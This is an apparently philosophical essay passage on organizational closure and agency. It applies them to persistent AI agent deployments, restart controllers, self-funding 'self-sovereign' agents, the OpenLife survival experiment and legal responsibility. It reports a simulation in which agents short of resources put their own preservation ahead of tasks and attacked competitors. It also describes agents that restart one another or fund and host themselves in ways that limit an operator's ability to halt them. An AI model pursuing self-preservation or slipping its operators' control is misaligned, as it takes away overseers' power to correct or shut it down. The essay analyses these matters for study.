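The sea slug *Elysia chlorotica* has a closer partnership. It eats algae and keeps their chloroplasts, the parts that carry out photosynthesis, alive in its own gut cells, where they can feed it for months. Hernández and Vecchi cite evidence that the slug also makes proteins the chloroplasts need to keep working, so each partner helps to maintain the other.

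An individual engineer's relation to a cluster is more like that of the microbes to the bacteria. The cluster may fail without the engineer, but the engineer doesn't need the cluster to stay alive. During the outages, engineers did rely on the failing systems to do their work. OpenAI's engineers couldn't reach the control plane, and AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before recovery could continue. But the engineers were using the software as an Erlang request handler uses a cache, and it wasn't producing or maintaining them.

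The case for closure is better if the member of the loop is the engineering team, because a team can cease to exist while everyone in it remains healthy. For a company that sells an online service, the loop would be

engineering team → infrastructure → paying customers → engineering team

The team maintains the infrastructure, the infrastructure keeps the customers, and their payments keep the team employed. The money is a supply, since the company spends it, but the customer base lasts from one payment to the next. The loop also mixes fast and slow processes, as Montévil and Mossio say a closed system must. A team can spend hours repairing infrastructure that then runs for months, whereas a loss of customers might take months to lead to layoffs.

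The loop closes only if there is an arrow from the customers to the team. If a charity's volunteers run a cluster for people who pay nothing, the volunteers maintain the cluster and the cluster serves its users, but the users may do nothing to keep the volunteers there. Grouping volunteers and users together as "the people" would still create arrows in both directions between the people and the cluster. A homorheism excludes this false loop because no loop in the detailed graph corresponds to it.

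It is also doubtful whether cloud providers count as members. OpenAI needed its provider's staff to restore the databases, but a provider with many other customers could lose one and carry on, like the microbes that clean the water. If one customer supplied most of the provider's revenue, each would depend on the other. After the power failure, OpenAI planned a software layer under its own control that would make switching databases faster and so reduce its dependence on the provider.

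Where the loop holds, some of the earlier objections no longer apply. The people who write the desired state are now inside the system, and a bad enough mistake can threaten the company that pays them. If every copy of a program's image disappeared, the team could write the program again. Processors and electricity would still come from outside the system.

But the closed system would then be the business, and the software would be one part of it. Montévil and Mossio advise ascribing closure only to the largest closed set in a description, so the certificate loop inside a cluster would no longer count as closed in its own right. Taken literally, this advice also implies that an engineer's body stops being closed when the engineer joins the company. The body clearly has its own closure whoever employs the engineer, but including the employer in the graph doesn't show that the software does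 too.

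## What follows for persistent agent deployments

An AI agent that a company deploys in January may still be working in April with the same name, plan and history. Its age is poor evidence of whether it has kept itself going or whether it intends to, though from outside it may look as if both are true. Closure concerns only the first of these questions.

### Persistence without an aim

On Cloudflare's platform, routine updates would interrupt such an agent many times in three months, and the platform would restart it each time. Cloudflare presents this as a convenience, since programmers don't have to manage health checks or restart logic. An agent could therefore last for months without any code or prompt text about its own continuation. The nearest thing in Cloudflare's project-manager example is a start-up function that schedules a check for overdue tasks at nine every morning and is safe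 to repeat after each restart.

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that persistence is too weak a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all stay stable or return to a familiar state, but the norms behind their persistence have different origins. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats goal persistence and independent operation as separate dimensions of agency. Neither is the same as a long deployment, since an agent might hold to one goal through thousands of steps without doing anything to stay running, and a platform might keep restarting an agent that loses its goal every time.

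None of this shows that an agent lacks an aim to continue. Its behavior when continuing conflicts with its task would be better evidence than a restart by the platform, because the agent doesn't choose the restart. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which language-model agents short of resources could put their own preservation ahead of their assigned tasks, even attacking competitors. The setting was artificial, but the result at least concerns the agents' own choices.

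### Ending a run and ending a deployment

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that reorders stock. The example is hypothetical, but its parts work like those of the platforms described earlier.

- The agent's stored state is a database that holds its past orders and current plan.
- Its wake-up schedule has the platform send it a message at nine every morning. If the schedule is missing, the agent's start-up code creates it again.
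- Its desired state is a record that declares one copy. A controller starts a copy whenever it counts none.

A run lasts from when a copy of the agent starts until it stops, while the deployment lasts as long as the platform would start another copy.

| Act | Who can do it | Effect on the run | Effect on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program exits after finishing its work | The agent | Ends | Continues, because the controller starts a new copy |
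| Someone stops the running copy | Human operators | Ends | Continues, for the same reason |
| Someone deletes the schedule | The agent or human operators | Continues, but idle | Continues, and the next start restores the schedule |
| Someone deletes the stored state | The agent or human operators | Continues with whatever is in memory | Continues, but the next copy has no history |
| The model provider rejects the agent's requests | The provider | Continues, but does no useful work | Continues |
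| Someone declares zero copies | The wholesaler's administrator | Ends | Stops until someone declares a copy again |
| Someone deletes the record, the stored state and the agent's credentials | The administrator | Ends | Ends, unless a backup survives |
| The hosting company closes the account | The hosting company | Ends | Ends on that host |

The agent can end a run but not the deployment. If the model's output indicated that no work remained and the program exited, the controller would soon start a new copy. The controller would also keep replacing a faulty program that exited as soon as it started, so that program's deployment would be just as persistent.

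Declaring zero copies suspends the agent, because its stored state survives and someone can start it again. Deleting everything is final, but it also destroys the records of what the agent did. An administrator who suspects a fault would therefore do better to declare zero copies first and delete the data later, if at all.

The administrator's authority depends on who else can change the record. If another program sets the copy count, the administrator has to change that program's instructions too, or it may set the count back to one. In a group of agents that restart one another, stopping one member would end only its current run, because the others can restart it. The group therefore needs one record that covers every member and that only human operators can change.

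### Three conditions of agency

*Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, offers a much stricter test than persistence. A system is an agent, on their account, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.
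- Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of its dealings with its environment. Someone who dives off a cliff meets this condition and someone who falls off doesn't, though their bodies move in almost the same way.
- Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by norms of its own. In the simplest living things, these come from what the system needs in order to continue.

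The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient but do not follow any of the patient's own norms, so they are not actions. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the source of the warmth. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

Suppose the wholesaler now has three agents, one each for ordering, pricing and delivery. Each checks on the other two every minute and has the platform restart either one if it has stopped. Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss such a fleet, but their conditions for agency don't require an agent to be alive, and they leave open whether a group can be an agent.

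They define an individual as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down on its own. The fleet seems to qualify if a crashed agent stays down until a neighbour has it restarted. But if the platform also maintains a declared number of copies of each agent, it will restart a crashed agent itself. The checks are then redundant, and the fleet is three separate deployments rather than one network. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, objects that the designer of an artificial system always sets its boundaries. In the fleet, the designer would be whoever decided which three agents should check on one another.

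An agent can also have a secure identity without being an individual in this sense. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent built on a tiny neural network whose 416 weights all derive from a secret key. A test version of Solana, a public blockchain, checks the weights against a stored fingerprint at every step, and it rejected a substituted network. This check makes it hard to pass off another program as the agent, but it doesn't keep the agent running. During a 2.36-day trial, its host had to resume the agent twice, and Suzuki acknowledges that the operator can still halt or seize it.

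The fleet comes closer to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry, because its agents place orders and change prices. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) holds that a language model partly fails this condition because it does not initiate and sustain its interactions. An agent that sets its own alarms does somewhat better. Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition is harder to meet, because it requires a system's interactions with its environment to help maintain the system. Agents maintain the fleet when they restart one another, but this happens inside the fleet, and the stock they order from outside maintains the wholesaler instead. The fleet would come closer to meeting the definition if its orders earned the money to pay for its own hosting.

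Normativity is the least likely of the three conditions to be met. A programmer wrote the rule that all three agents should be running, and Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function to optimize. They also count a central controller as an external constraint if it applies a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. Having each agent check the others removes the central controller, but the rule is still fixed.

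The views of closure lead to different conclusions about the fleet:

| View | What it implies about the fleet |
|---|---|
| The standard of repair comes from outside | It has no norms of its own, so it is not an agent even if its restarts form a closed loop |
| Restarting a part is not producing it | It is not an individual, because it never makes the code or models that its members run on |
| A designed system can close on itself | It could become an individual by storing and rebuilding its own programs, as Dalek partly does, but this alone would not give it norms |
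| Closure comes in degrees | It may have some tendency to closure, but not enough to make up for a missing condition |
| The human operators are part of the closed system | The fleet and its operators may meet all three conditions together, although the fleet doesn't meet them alone |

Tomczyk supports something like the last of these. Tomczyk thinks a person using a computer program, or an organized group of people, can meet all three conditions, but only because the living members supply the motives and norms. Tomczyk also reports Fred Cummins's argument that if an observer treats the kitten's whole family as one system, the source of the warmth is inside it, and the family passes. We can include the wholesaler's staff in the same way, but then the agent is the staff and software together.

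### Targets, money and repair rules

A deployment would move towards closure if it gained control of its desired state, resources and repair rules, but control alone would not be enough. If the ordering agent were allowed to set its own copy count but always wrote "one" because its prompt specified that number, the standard would still come from outside the deployment. The count would have to change with what the deployment needed to continue.

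Money is a supply, and an organizationally closed system can import its supplies. But the arrangement that delivers the money, such as a sponsor's agreement to pay monthly, persists after each payment, so it acts as a constraint. An agent helps maintain this arrangement, which it depends on, if its work keeps its customers paying, but not if a sponsor pays regardless of what the agent does.

Repair rules include the programs that rebuild failed parts and the tests that check whether a repair worked. Dalek's language model could write a missing repair program, but a person had to notice the loss and specify the replacement.

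Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a kind of agent that would have much of this control. They define it as a long-lived AI system that keeps itself running with resources it obtains and manages itself, and that makes plans and carries them out online without people having to stay involved. It has four properties:

- It can work without real-time human oversight.
- It can obtain and spend enough resources to do without a fixed human sponsor.
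- It can continue on different infrastructure.
- It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues arrange these properties into four levels. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can end the agent by stopping its program or withdrawing its credentials. An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own funds and breaks even, which they write as

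E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right cover model calls, outside tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 adds continuity beyond a single host, and level 4 adds reliable self-modification.

They argue that the technical parts of a level 4 agent already exist separately, and call such agents a near-term possibility. But they accept that nobody has yet built a fully self-sovereign one. Existing attempts are partial, and most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a novelty cryptocurrency. In a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, even leading agents had success rates as low as 2.5 per cent, although newer agents may do better.

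There is even less evidence about profit, because comprehensive benchmarks of both revenue and cost are lacking. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it broke even. They add that small errors build up over long tasks, and that an agent trying to improve itself can break things that used to work. Their case for the near term therefore rests mostly on the parts improving and being combined, and much less on any agent having supported itself for long.

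Even a level 4 agent would not necessarily be closed, because it would buy its computing from companies and might depend on a model it could not rebuild. Qu and colleagues also limit their analysis to agents whose developers set a top-level goal that the agent doesn't rewrite, such as sustained revenue or long-term survival.

A survival goal is a difficult case for the argument from external standards. The developer chose it, but on Mossio and Bich's account a norm is a system's own if the system exists partly because of its own activity. An agent that maintained its own conditions of existence could therefore have a norm of its own that happened to match the developer's instruction. The instruction alone doesn't give the agent such a norm, since a sponsored agent can have the same instruction in its prompt.

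### Six agents on a budget

The OpenLife experiment gave agents a reason to sustain themselves and recorded how far they got. Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on four different language models for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had long-term memory, tools, internet access and a means of payment, but no assigned task. They woke at regular intervals. Each model call reduced a budget, and running out counted as death. The starting balance was $600, and the agents had to earn money online to continue beyond it.

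None of them earned enough, so from 9 May the researchers supported them with an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 79 an agent called sami collected its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own, and it equaled eight hours of the allowance.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents' design and partly to an internet built for human users, with phone verification and similar barriers. They also noticed that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to keep itself going. The agents therefore lasted twelve weeks only because of the researchers' financial support, even though their prompts and budgets were designed around their own persistence.

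They did gain some control over their later runs. At first the agents woke every five minutes, and waking up only to go back to sleep used most of the daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. The agents also rewrote the files that described who they were and how they should act, which the platform loaded each time they woke. This forms a small loop:

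run → self-description → next run

Outside that loop, people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. They could also halt any agent.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. Over time, the agents started more of their activity without a prompt, and each agent's unprompted writing became easier to tell from the others'. Using four different models may explain some of the differences between agents, but it doesn't explain why those differences grew. In late April, the researchers removed a default instruction against pursuing self-preservation and began telling the agents that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues think these changes plausibly caused much of the rise in spontaneous activity. The agents could also come across descriptions of the project, the researchers kept changing the software, and there was no control group.

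Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. They saw no attempts to bypass containment, but they don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, because the experiment was closely monitored.

### Who answers for a system that repairs itself

A fleet could meet all three conditions of agency and still not be answerable for what it did, just as a bacterium meets them but nobody blames it for an infection. Tomczyk similarly separates agency from responsibility, arguing that when a person and a machine form one agent, responsibility belongs to the person, the only part capable of reflection. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the difference between human and artificial participants in a conversation is structural rather than quantitative. If so, better self-repair would not be enough to make software answerable.

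The views of closure matter more for deciding which people to hold responsible. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering agent crashes just after buying 10,000 units, restarts, and buys them again. If the standard of repair comes from outside, whoever wrote that standard is an obvious candidate, because under it a running copy was enough for a successful repair, with no check for an earlier order. The argument that a restart produces nothing new points to whoever supplied the code, since each restart brings back the same fault.

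Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent's model has rewritten the recovery program, because no person wrote the faulty line. Qu and colleagues warn that the more an agent changes after deployment, the harder it is to trace harm back to a particular author. Responsibility often depends on a system's history, though closure may not, and the person or company that let the agent change its repair rules and spend money can still be asked why. A record of each change to the repair rules, and of who allowed it, would make harm easier to trace.

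Even if closure is a matter of degree, finding that 40 per cent of a cluster's constraints belong to a closed set does not relieve its human operators of 40 per cent of their responsibility. If the closed system includes the operators, it is the whole business, which a customer can already sue. The business would still need to establish who had authority over the number of copies, the payments and the repair rules.

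Qu and colleagues say the law currently holds developers, deployers or operators liable and does not recognize AI software as a legal actor. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability case against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. For self-sovereign agents, Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal personality, under which a court could fine an agent, freeze its funds or require it to carry insurance. Victims could then claim against the agent when they can't reach an owner, but owners could also shift the blame onto software. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep people liable if they materially enable a deployment or benefit from it. The wholesaler's agent doesn't raise this problem, because it has an owner, a hosting account and an administrator who can set its copy count to zero.
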